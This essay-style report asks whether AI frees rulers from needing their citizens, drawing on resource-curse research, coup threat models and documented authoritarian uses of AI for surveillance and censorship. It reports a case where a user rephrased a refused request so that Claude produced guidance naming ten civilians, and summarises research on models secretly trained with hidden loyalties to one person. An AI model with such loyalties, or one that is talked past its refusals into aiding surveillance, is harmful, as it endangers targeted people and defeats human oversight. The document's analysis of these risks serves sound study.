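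Countries where oil is running out have also tended to become more democratic. *Declining Oil Production* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that could reflect a worldwide trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

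Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), still found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Most of this research measures whether a regime survives or becomes democratic, so it provides much less evidence on whether oil money makes a ruler more brutal at home or more aggressive abroad.

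### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine extend the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to governments and companies losing their reasons to invest in people because AI can do the work more cheaply. For example, a government that no longer benefits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even though many parents will still want human teachers.

Drago and Laine expect income from AI to free rulers from their citizens more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, but AI with capable robots could replace them too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and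 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries began to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, it would be a sign that their governments were coming to need their citizens less.

Carvalho argues that AI could end a mutual dependence between rich and poor that has lasted throughout history. Even feudal lords needed people to grow their food and manage their estates. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, uses the profit to buy food and hire staff, and pays tax at several of these steps. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household. It would need no workers or customers, and there would be no sales or wages to tax.

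Carvalho also thinks people might become less productive. If AI improves from outperforming half of all programmers to outperforming 85% of them, fewer students will learn programming, so the same AI might outperform 95% of the next generation. In the worked example, this would reduce citizens' contribution further.

He presents this as an unlikely worst case, set mainly in the United States, and leaves China to specialists. His paper therefore gives reason to worry about AGI in any country, but little evidence that an authoritarian government would use it more harmfully than a democratic one.

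The history of oil suggests that whether income from AI frees rulers from their citizens depends largely on who receives it. An authoritarian government that rents its AI from American companies would be in the position of oil states before the 1970s, when foreigners took most of the profit. If competition drives down the price of AI, there may be little profit for anyone. But a ruler could still use cheap, rented AI to replace officials and soldiers, and would then need citizens less even without earning income from AI.

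Even a ruler who owns the AI may depend on customers. Most oil states sell their oil abroad, so they can prosper while their people are poor. But a government whose AI companies sell mainly at home needs people or businesses there that can afford their products. Drago and Laine reply that companies could trade with one another and with the state, producing whatever their owners want, such as weapons or settlements on Mars. That is possible in principle, but today's AI companies earn their money from ordinary businesses and consumers, and they would lose much of that income if wages collapsed before such an economy existed.

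### Norway

Norway is the usual counterexample. It is among the world's most democratic countries, and it has saved its oil income in a fund that Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They credit its success to the institutions it had when it found oil. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and an active press. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Ross also saw no damage to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

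If AI income works like oil income, an authoritarian government should be more likely to misuse it than an established democracy. This is the best evidence in the resource-curse literature for treating the two kinds of state differently.

But Norway is only a mild test, because its fuel exports were 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait, and its government still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Norwegians also staff the army, courts and ministries. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large windfall while it still needs its citizens, but there has never been a democracy that didn't need their work at all.

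The timing of reforms also matters. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* points out that institutions which let rulers avoid accountability also let them block reform easily. Advising a government to submit to public oversight is therefore of little use once it has the money to ignore the public. If the same is true of AI, democracies need to strengthen their checks on rulers before AI income becomes large, and an authoritarian government that already has the income is unlikely to adopt such checks.

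### The people who run the AI

Any ruler would need other people to maintain the country's data centres, supply the chips and electricity, and train the models. These people could become the new winning coalition, and selectorate theory suggests that their power would depend on how easily the ruler could replace them. If a ruler needed 1,000 engineers and could choose them from a million qualified people, then by the formula above, the ruler could keep them loyal with 0.1% of the state's revenue. If only those 1,000 people in the country could do the job, W and S would be equal, and in principle they could demand all of the revenue.

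A small group of workers can threaten a ruler who depends on oil income. Iran's government spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979, according to the sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Ross cites. The Shah still fell that year, after strikes by oil workers had cut off much of his income.

This would protect ordinary citizens only if the engineers took their side. A small, well-paid group might prefer to keep its privileges, as the officers of a junta often do. Its bargaining power might not last, because AGI could by definition do most of the engineers' work. The ruler would then depend on AI systems obeying orders and on whoever supplied the chips. If the country imported its chips or rented its AI, the ruler could end up depending on a foreign government.

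### Would abundance make rulers generous?

If AI made a country ten or a hundred times richer, a ruler could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of the budget. In the worked example, concessions cost 25, which is 25% of a budget of 100 but 2.5% of a budget of 1,000. A ruler might well pay that to avoid trouble.

Drago and Laine accept that abundance would cushion people but don't think it would make them secure. Governments compete with one another however rich they are, and greed has no natural limit. People without power also could not protect an arrangement that depended on their ruler's goodwill.

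Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently rulers of oil states can treat people who have little power. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare the two countries. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, both later received slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

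Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AGI, which could use AI to detect opponents early and drones to defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who had bought off the public could return to repression at any time.

Oman also shows that a ruler can be generous without granting freedom, for example by paying for hospitals but not allowing a free press. Abundance makes hospitals easier to afford, but it doesn't reduce the political risk of a free press. That risk may even grow with the income at stake, as it did when the budget in the example rose to 1,000. Repression was only slightly better for the ruler in that case, however. If it also carried a 1% risk of losing power, it would be worth 950.4 to the ruler, less than the 955.5 from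 conceding. For a very rich ruler, small differences in the risk of losing power matter more than the cost of either policy.

### Having a motive and acting on it

A ruler with a financial incentive to repress people won't necessarily do it. Some rulers care about their country's welfare or their own reputation, and all of them inherit laws and habits that are slow to change. Drago and Laine accept this but think that incentives usually determine the outcome in the long run. Farming societies almost everywhere became hierarchical, and industrial societies generally gave people more freedom and education. They also argue that competition limits a ruler's choice, because a government that spends heavily on people who add nothing to its strength could fall behind one that spends the money on AI.

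China's government has censored the press and suppressed protest for decades while relying on the work and taxes of more than a billion people. Since that reliance didn't prevent repression, losing it may increase repression less than selectorate theory suggests. AGI could have a larger effect on how the government treats people who don't protest, because it would weaken the strong economic reasons China's leaders have had to educate workers and keep them healthy.

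The argument about motive is therefore strongest for governments that face few checks on their power but still depend on their citizens. Rulers who are already funded by oil depend on their citizens less, so income from AI would change their motives less.

### Misuse in democracies

Elected leaders would face some of the same incentives. In Carvalho's American scenario, fear of falling behind China leads the government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data protection. It then helps to finance them, limits competition between them and guards their secrets, until the companies and the security services are hard to tell apart. As AI replaces workers, income tax revenue falls and the state needs money from the AI companies, which gives the companies a say in public spending. Each step looks like a sensible response to the one before, so this could happen without a conspiracy.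 Some supporters of an American lead recommend policies close to these.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper. Like Amodei and Aschenbrenner, they fear that AI would remove the need for soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. A developer might secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and that loyalty might go unnoticed as the model spread through the government and the army. Or a few people at one company or agency might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

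The first route is the most direct threat to an established democracy, because a leader could follow it while appearing to modernise the government. The paper describes how a coup could happen, so it isn't evidence that anyone is planning one. But the routes it describes are as open to an American president or company executive as to a foreign dictator.

A dispute in early 2026 showed that the rules for government use of AI are unsettled. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in such surveillance and that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces use what they buy. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved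 to declare the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Permitting every lawful use could therefore allow surveillance that was impractical when legislators wrote the law. The Pentagon also had a point, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company's refusal is also not a reliable safeguard if the government can buy from a competitor. Legislators could set limits that bind every supplier and agency,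 with more democratic authority than a contract.

### Power inside companies

A company that controls AGI could have some of the same powers as a government that does. Carvalho describes a business that dismisses most of its staff and rebuilds its operations around AI. The AI supplier could then raise its price and take much of the business's profit, or punish the business by cutting off access. Cutting off a whole country could have an effect like a general strike. A supplier could also quietly provide a worse version of the AI, and the victims might not know.

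Owning companies through other companies can concentrate this power further. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of each of ten companies worth $10 billion, and each of those buys 51% of ten more companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls businesses worth $300 billion in total with an effective stake of about $90 billion.

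Competition would weaken such threats, because customers could switch suppliers. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Carvalho thought strong competition was more likely. But he warns that governments might restrict powerful models for security reasons and so protect the leading companies from competitors. He also expects AI to end rulers' dependence on workers even if the AI industry is competitive, so competition would deal with only part of the problem.

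### What elections, courts and a free press add

The main reason to expect less misuse in a democracy is that voters and judges can punish it. Return to the ruler who gets 80 from AI and 20 from citizens. Repression leaves 90 and concessions leave 75, so the ruler represses. Now suppose that repression carries a probability q of removal from office, after which the ruler gets nothing. Repression is then worth

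90 × (1 − q)

This is less than 75 if q, the chance that voters or courts will remove the ruler, is greater than one sixth. Concessions are then the better choice, even though citizens supply only a fifth of the budget. In a state with no free elections or independent courts, q may be close to zero.

In practice, q depends on people. A judge can order a government to stop, but officials have to carry out the order. Journalists often learn about abuses from employees who object to them. A president who refuses to leave office needs soldiers or police to cooperate. If AI systems that answer only to the president do these jobs, the same constitution gives much less protection. Secrecy would also weaken that protection, because voters and legislators can't object to uses of AI that they don't know about. A long emergency, including a race with China, would weaken it too if it persuaded people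 to accept fewer checks.

To address these weak points, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup and that outside experts examine models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the most capable systems, so that no single office has them to itself. Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit economic power even when it doesn't raise consumer prices, and suggests filling some seats in the legislature by lot. He also wants other democracies to build their own AI so that they don't depend on the United States.

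Some of these safeguards conflict with staying ahead of China. Sharing access to the best models makes them harder to keep secret, and a government that wants the fastest progress may prefer to support a few large companies. If a democracy put off the safeguards until it had won, it would have to adopt them when its leaders need citizens least.

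## How authoritarian governments use AI for repression

Even a ruler who no longer needs citizens' work or taxes has to find and stop opponents, which takes a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informants for a population of 16 million. AI already does some of this work for authoritarian governments, though it does much more surveillance than arresting.

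### From collecting data to making arrests

Police can gather far more video and text than officers can review, and AI can sort it for them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the client was a government, but OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the probe. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request for a system that would download the posts and videos of "key persons", analyse them and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. People would still have to get access to the data for such systems and decide what counts as extremist.

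Facial recognition identifies people on the street, and language models can help identify them online. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several state-linked surveillance operations that used Claude between January and July. The operations originated in China, Iran and west Africa, according to Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). A Chinese-language digest, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), describes individual cases. In one, Claude refused to write a surveillance report but produced guidance that named ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. In another, an automated system reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news reports a day.

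Some of these operations targeted dissidents who had moved abroad. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analyse them in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, a paper for Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital surveillance. They argue that such work used to require linguists, trained analysts and software engineers, and that AI can now replace some of them. AI can turn scattered public information into a report on a person's contacts, political views, location and weaknesses. Officers could use these reports to follow people or recruit informants, but the researchers found no proof that any of the operations had led to a physical attack.

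Governments also want to find people before they act. Another user in OpenAI's 2025 cases asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority in China. The proposal did not define "high-risk", and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the system.

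Predicting dissent is difficult because organisers are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a protest, and a system correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will be organisers. An officer who can check five people a day would need about 20,000 working days to check them all. Language models could do much of this checking. A government could also skip it and stop everyone flagged from travelling, if they have no independent court to appeal to. False alarms are therefore less of an obstacle for an authoritarian government than for police who must convince a judge.

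Censorship is easier to automate because a mistaken deletion does the government little harm. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship. Some systems scan and delete posts within seconds, according to StratNews Global. An ASPI test with 200 images found that Chinese models censor pictures as well as text. When researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it described people holding signs with "incorrect statements" (Global Issues, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, 2026). Readers are less likely to notice a misleading answer than a missing post. Officials still have to decide what to ban and update the rules as people invent new code words.

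Punishment depends much more on people. Some Chinese courts use AI to recommend sentences or predict who will reoffend, but police still make the arrests. The best evidence of this division of labour comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit reports on what police called "cyber special operations". The campaign had 300 operators in one province alone, who had tried Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. AI helped with monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but officers interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident.

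The online part of the campaign often failed. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The user also claimed that harassment had driven some dissidents to stop posting. OpenAI could not verify this but took it seriously because of the physical and psychological pressure the user described.

Refusals by American models and account closures are weak barriers to misuse. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Anthropic closed the accounts behind a domestic surveillance system but could not switch the system off, because it ran entirely on local models.

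These cases come from two American companies that can see only their own users, so the cases probably leave out most of what governments do with local models. The companies also have an interest in presenting American AI as the democratic alternative. The cases are good evidence that officials and contractors are trying to use language models for repression, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

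### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest. It used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One police contract from Heilongjiang Province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

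They first estimated whether unrest leads police to buy AI. In outline, their equation is

AI purchases next quarter = β × Unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + other factors

A prefecture is the level of government below a province. The prefecture effect accounts for lasting differences between prefectures, such as one always having more unrest than another, and the quarter effect accounts for national trends. The estimate of β was about 0.20, so one standard deviation more unrest led to 0.20 standard deviations more AI purchases. This means 18 more events led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, which suggests police were reacting to events.

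A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for AI, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to predict unrest, since it affects whether people gather in the streets but local officials can't control it. An algorithm chose predictors from 18 weather measures, combinations of them, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and the researchers used only the unrest that these predicted. This raised the estimate of β to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the result depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data. The median across 100 random divisions was 0.24, which is a safer figure.

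The method assumes that weather affects AI purchases only through unrest. It also relies on days with unrest elsewhere, because weather alone did not predict local unrest well.

The next question was whether the AI reduced later unrest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so places with more AI may have more protests even if the AI works. Beraja and colleagues therefore examined whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already had more AI:

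Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + prefecture effect + quarter effect

In the main estimate, one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations with an average amount of AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, with one standard deviation more AI. The reduction was at least half where police had bought cameras as well as AI, though cameras alone had no detectable effect.

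The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about half. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so something else about the heavy buyers could explain the result. Better local government is one possibility, but AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had no clear effect on unrest. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the estimate.

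Censorship could also distort the result if prefectures with more AI were better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues point out that China's censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. The researchers also found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, although these differ in political sensitivity. Even so, fewer reported protests do not mean people have fewer grievances.

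The paper also reports that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology seems to have saved some labour while making analysts more important.

### How repression helped AI companies

Economists have often expected autocracies to innovate less, partly because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. Facial recognition may be an exception. A company with a police contract gets money and access to surveillance video, and it can reuse the data to improve its products for shops and banks.

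Beraja and colleagues followed companies after their first police contract in a prefecture that had just had above-median unrest. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these products were for commercial customers. The companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting AI than companies whose first contract, in a prefecture with similar unrest, came from another part of government. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts produced less.

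The effect of police contracts in particular is less certain. Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with other government contracts in places with similar levels of unrest, and the difference was also about ten products. It fell to four, and was no longer statistically significant, after they adjusted for company size and contract value. They argue that this adjusts for too much, because police demand helps companies partly through valuable contracts.

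If repression helps companies innovate, a government can become better at both repression and AI. An authoritarian state's misuse of AI could then improve its chances of taking the lead in AGI, and critics could not assume that repression will eventually hold China's AI industry back. However, Beraja and colleagues do not establish that repression speeds up the industry overall. They studied only facial recognition, so they could not tell whether that field drew talent away from others. They also do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

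The effect is probably weaker for the systems that might lead to AGI. Police have huge collections of face images, which facial-recognition companies need. Developers of frontier language models need chips and text, which surveillance cameras don't supply.

### Selling surveillance abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, while American exports had no such bias.

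Three American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had restricted some of these sales, but the Chinese pattern also appears in deals made before the first restriction in 2018. Most of the deals come from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years with more unrest, although this estimate is close to the threshold of statistical significance. Mature democracies did not do this, and purchases from the United States showed no similar rise. The buyers' imports of Chinese weapons rose in the same years, which suggests that surveillance AI was part of a broader crackdown. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes the ability to suppress any protest as the main danger of AI in authoritarian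 states.

Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the AI caused this, since a government that wants more control may both buy surveillance systems and rig elections. They found a similar but less certain decline in countries that bought American systems. Of the 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the purchases had no effect.

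China can spread tools of repression without having AGI or a commanding economic lead. Buyers can also turn to other suppliers, so an American lead in AI would not by itself keep these tools from autocrats.

### Replacing the people who enforce orders

East Germany's rulers knew a great deal about their opponents from the Stasi's files, but to stay in power they also needed people who were willing to use violence against those opponents. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting there did not stop them. The Berlin Wall fell a month later.

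Large-scale repression requires people to watch, judge, arrest, guard and sometimes kill, so a ruler has to avoid orders that too many of them would refuse. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear that AGI would remove this need for human cooperation. AGI could do the watching and judging, and robots or drones under its control could do the rest.

A ruler would benefit from automating repression long before machines could do all of the work. Suppose a garrison has 5,000 soldiers and it takes 1,000 of them to clear protesters from a square. The ruler needs at least 20% of the garrison to obey. If drones reduce the number needed to 50, the ruler needs only 1% and can pick the most loyal. The other 99% could still rebel, but they could no longer protect the protesters just by staying in their barracks.

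As of 2026, AI had not come close to replacing the people who carry out repression in any recorded case. China's online campaigns still needed hundreds of operators, and police who bought facial recognition still hired officers. AGI that could do all computer-based work might replace most of the operators and analysts. It would replace the officers who make arrests only if robots became cheap and reliable enough to work in crowds where people were trying to break them.

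An AI system might also refuse an order. In one of the operations that Anthropic shut down, Claude rejected several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake identities. But a government that controls its own model can train it to comply, so refusals would protect people only if the developers resisted or the training failed. An AI that disobeyed because its training had failed might not do what citizens wanted either.

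### What a feared ruler can't find out

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which people hide what they think from a ruler they fear, so a more feared ruler knows less about them. Officials also hide information. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from starving villages.

AI does not automatically solve this problem, because it learns from what people say and what officials record. The share of people who openly oppose a ruler is

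Open opposition = Real opposition × (1 − Share of opponents who hide it)

Very different levels of real opposition can therefore look the same:

| Real opposition | Share who hide it | Open opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 80% | 6% |
| 60% | 90% | 6% |

With a billion more posts, the ruler would have a more accurate measure of the 6% but still wouldn't know which row is true. The difference between the rows matters because people may stop hiding their views once they see others protest. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why revolutions such as those of 1989 surprise almost everyone, including the opposition.

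Police records have a similar flaw. If officers search Uyghurs more often than other people, they will record more offences by Uyghurs. If the police then use a model trained on those records to decide whom to search, they will search even more Uyghurs, whether or not Uyghurs commit more offences.

Censorship makes the data worse. For example, an official who asked Alibaba's model why people were protesting about Xinjiang would have learned only that the claims on their signs were wrong. The government could keep an uncensored model for its own analysts, but it would have to trust them with information it hides from everyone else, and they might still soften bad news before it reached the country's leaders. ChatGPT has already polished status reports for China's online operators. Such help could make a failing campaign sound successful, though those reports did include the unflattering figure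 of fewer than 150 widely shared posts.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) likewise argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for autocrats, although many people expect it to make repression cheaper, faster and more precise.

However, a government can learn a lot from people's movements, purchases and private messages, which are much harder to disguise than what they say in public. Facial recognition only has to identify who was at a protest, and *AI-tocracy* suggests that this was enough to reduce unrest. AGI could combine these sources and might detect hidden opposition from small changes in behaviour. People would adapt, for example by leaving their phones at home, but that would make it harder to organise.

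Poor information hinders good government more than it hinders repression. A ruler who doesn't know why people are angry may choose policies that make them angrier, but may still be able to arrest whoever organises a protest.

### When the system fails or changes sides

Human enforcers usually defect a few at a time, but machines that run the same software can all fail together. If each of 1,000 guards independently has a 1% chance of changing sides, about ten will, and the ruler can survive that. If 1,000 robots run the same software and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking control of it, the ruler will usually lose none but could lose all 1,000 at once.

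The attacker could be a foreign government, the opposition or someone inside the regime. Surveillance systems hold information about ministers and generals as well as dissidents, so whoever controls the systems could use them to plan a coup. Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing power among an army, a secret police and a presidential guard that watch one another. They could do the same with AI by buying separate systems and keeping people in charge of some of them. That would make repression more expensive and preserve some of the rulers' dependence on people, which AGI was expected to end.

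This danger may delay rulers more than it stops them. A ruler who faces a revolt today may accept a small risk of losing control of the robots later, especially if the soldiers already seem unreliable. The Chinese police who bought facial recognition after unrest took a much smaller risk, since a faulty camera system can't overthrow the government. Their purchases are good reason to expect governments to want AGI for political control, but little evidence of whether rulers would trust it with weapons.

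A better guide would be what governments do as capable robots become available. If a government replaced riot police with machines, stopped requiring a human officer to approve the use of force, and put a single office in control of the machines, it would give up the protections rulers normally keep against their own security forces. It would also remove the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

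## How an AI lead becomes power over other countries

AI that helps a government control its own people could also help it put pressure on other countries, but coercing another country takes more than a large economy. Sytsma distinguishes a decisive economic advantage from the power to coerce. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea, yet it has failed for decades to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

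Trade gives a richer country power mainly when its partners can't do without that trade. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can draw smaller ones into trade and then exploit their dependence. A country that leads in AI could do this by threatening to cut off models, chips or cloud services. It could also spend its wealth on influence and foreign assets, or use its AI to build cyber and military strength.

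### Cutting off models and chips

A cutoff works only if the leading country's government can make its companies comply and the target has no quick replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that power over a bottleneck depends on the target's stockpile and how long new capacity takes to build. A country can stockpile chips but not access to a model that runs on a foreign company's computers.

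The United States showed how quickly foreign users can lose access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor weaknesses, all previously known, which other public models could also find.

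Allies got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), while the EU had to negotiate with the White House. On 30 June, Washington lifted the ban. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the ban.

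The published conditions bound Anthropic, not any foreign government, so this was not a clear case of coercion. But it shows that a democracy has this leverage and will use it without warning its allies. Elections and courts may restrain a government that mistreats its own citizens, but they protect foreigners much less. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

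How much a cutoff hurts depends on what the buyers were gaining. Take the country from the earlier example, which has a GDP of $100 billion and buys all its AI abroad. Each task costs foreign sellers $10, and an open-weight model, if there is one, can do it for $30. If the leader's government stops all sales, the yearly losses are:

| Sellers before the cutoff | Open-weight fallback | Buyers lose | Sellers lose |
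| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many, charging $10 | No | $4.05 billion | 0 |
| Many, charging $10 | Yes | $1.60 billion | 0 |
| One, charging $55 | No | $1.01 billion | $2.03 billion |
| One, charging about $30 | Yes | Almost 0 | $1.40 billion |

A leader can't charge its customers as much as they will pay and also keep them afraid of losing the service. If its prices already take most of what customers gain from AI, they lose little if the leader cuts them off. Lower prices make customers more dependent because they have more to lose. Lutnick made a similar point about chips in July 2025, when he said the US should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

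The table leaves out the disruption from a sudden cutoff. A company that had dismissed its staff and rebuilt its work around one model could not rehire them in a week, so its losses in the first months might exceed everything it had gained from the model. It could limit these losses by keeping a second supplier or a tested open-weight model ready.

### Rare earths as counter-pressure

A country that is behind in AI can also threaten the leader. According to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a briefing on American exposure, China controls roughly 60% of the world's mining of rare earths, more than 90% of refining and close to 90% of finished permanent magnets. Some of these 17 metals keep magnets working at high temperatures, which makes them essential to guided weapons, electric cars and the hardware in AI data centres.

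In April 2025 China sharply cut exports of rare earths and magnets to almost every country. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) describes this as retaliation for President Trump's tariffs and for American pressure to further restrict sales of Dutch chipmaking machines. The same month, the US blocked Nvidia's sales of its H20 AI chip to China, then reversed the ban in July. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025).

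*U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025) reports that China's commerce ministry denied this and said Washington had acted on its own initiative. Each account suited the government that gave it, since Lutnick could present the chips as something traded for magnets, while Beijing could deny that it owed anything for them. Given the timing, the shortage probably helped China, but the public record doesn't prove that Washington traded chips for magnets.

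In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which would have required a Chinese licence even for parts shipped between two other countries if they contained traces of Chinese rare earths. China suspended these rules for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and in November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate pause on restrictions for gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January. Short extensions let China renew the threat every few months. The April 2025 controls remain in force, and Teer found that exports had not returned to their original levels.

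Restricting supply gives the targeted countries a reason to find other sources. The US, Japan and, to a lesser extent, the EU now subsidise alternative production of these materials, and Teer wants them to coordinate tariffs and government purchasing so that new producers can survive Chinese competition. But most of the new projects will not reach full scale before about 2035. AGI might shorten the wait by designing magnets that need fewer rare earths, though the factories would still have to be built. Until new supply is available, an American lead in AI would depend partly on Chinese materials.

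### Buying influence and assets

A country whose AI lead made it much richer than all others could offer aid, loans and cheap infrastructure in return for votes at the United Nations, military bases or mines. It could also buy foreign companies whose products its AI industry needs. It would need money to spare and governments or owners willing to accept its offers.

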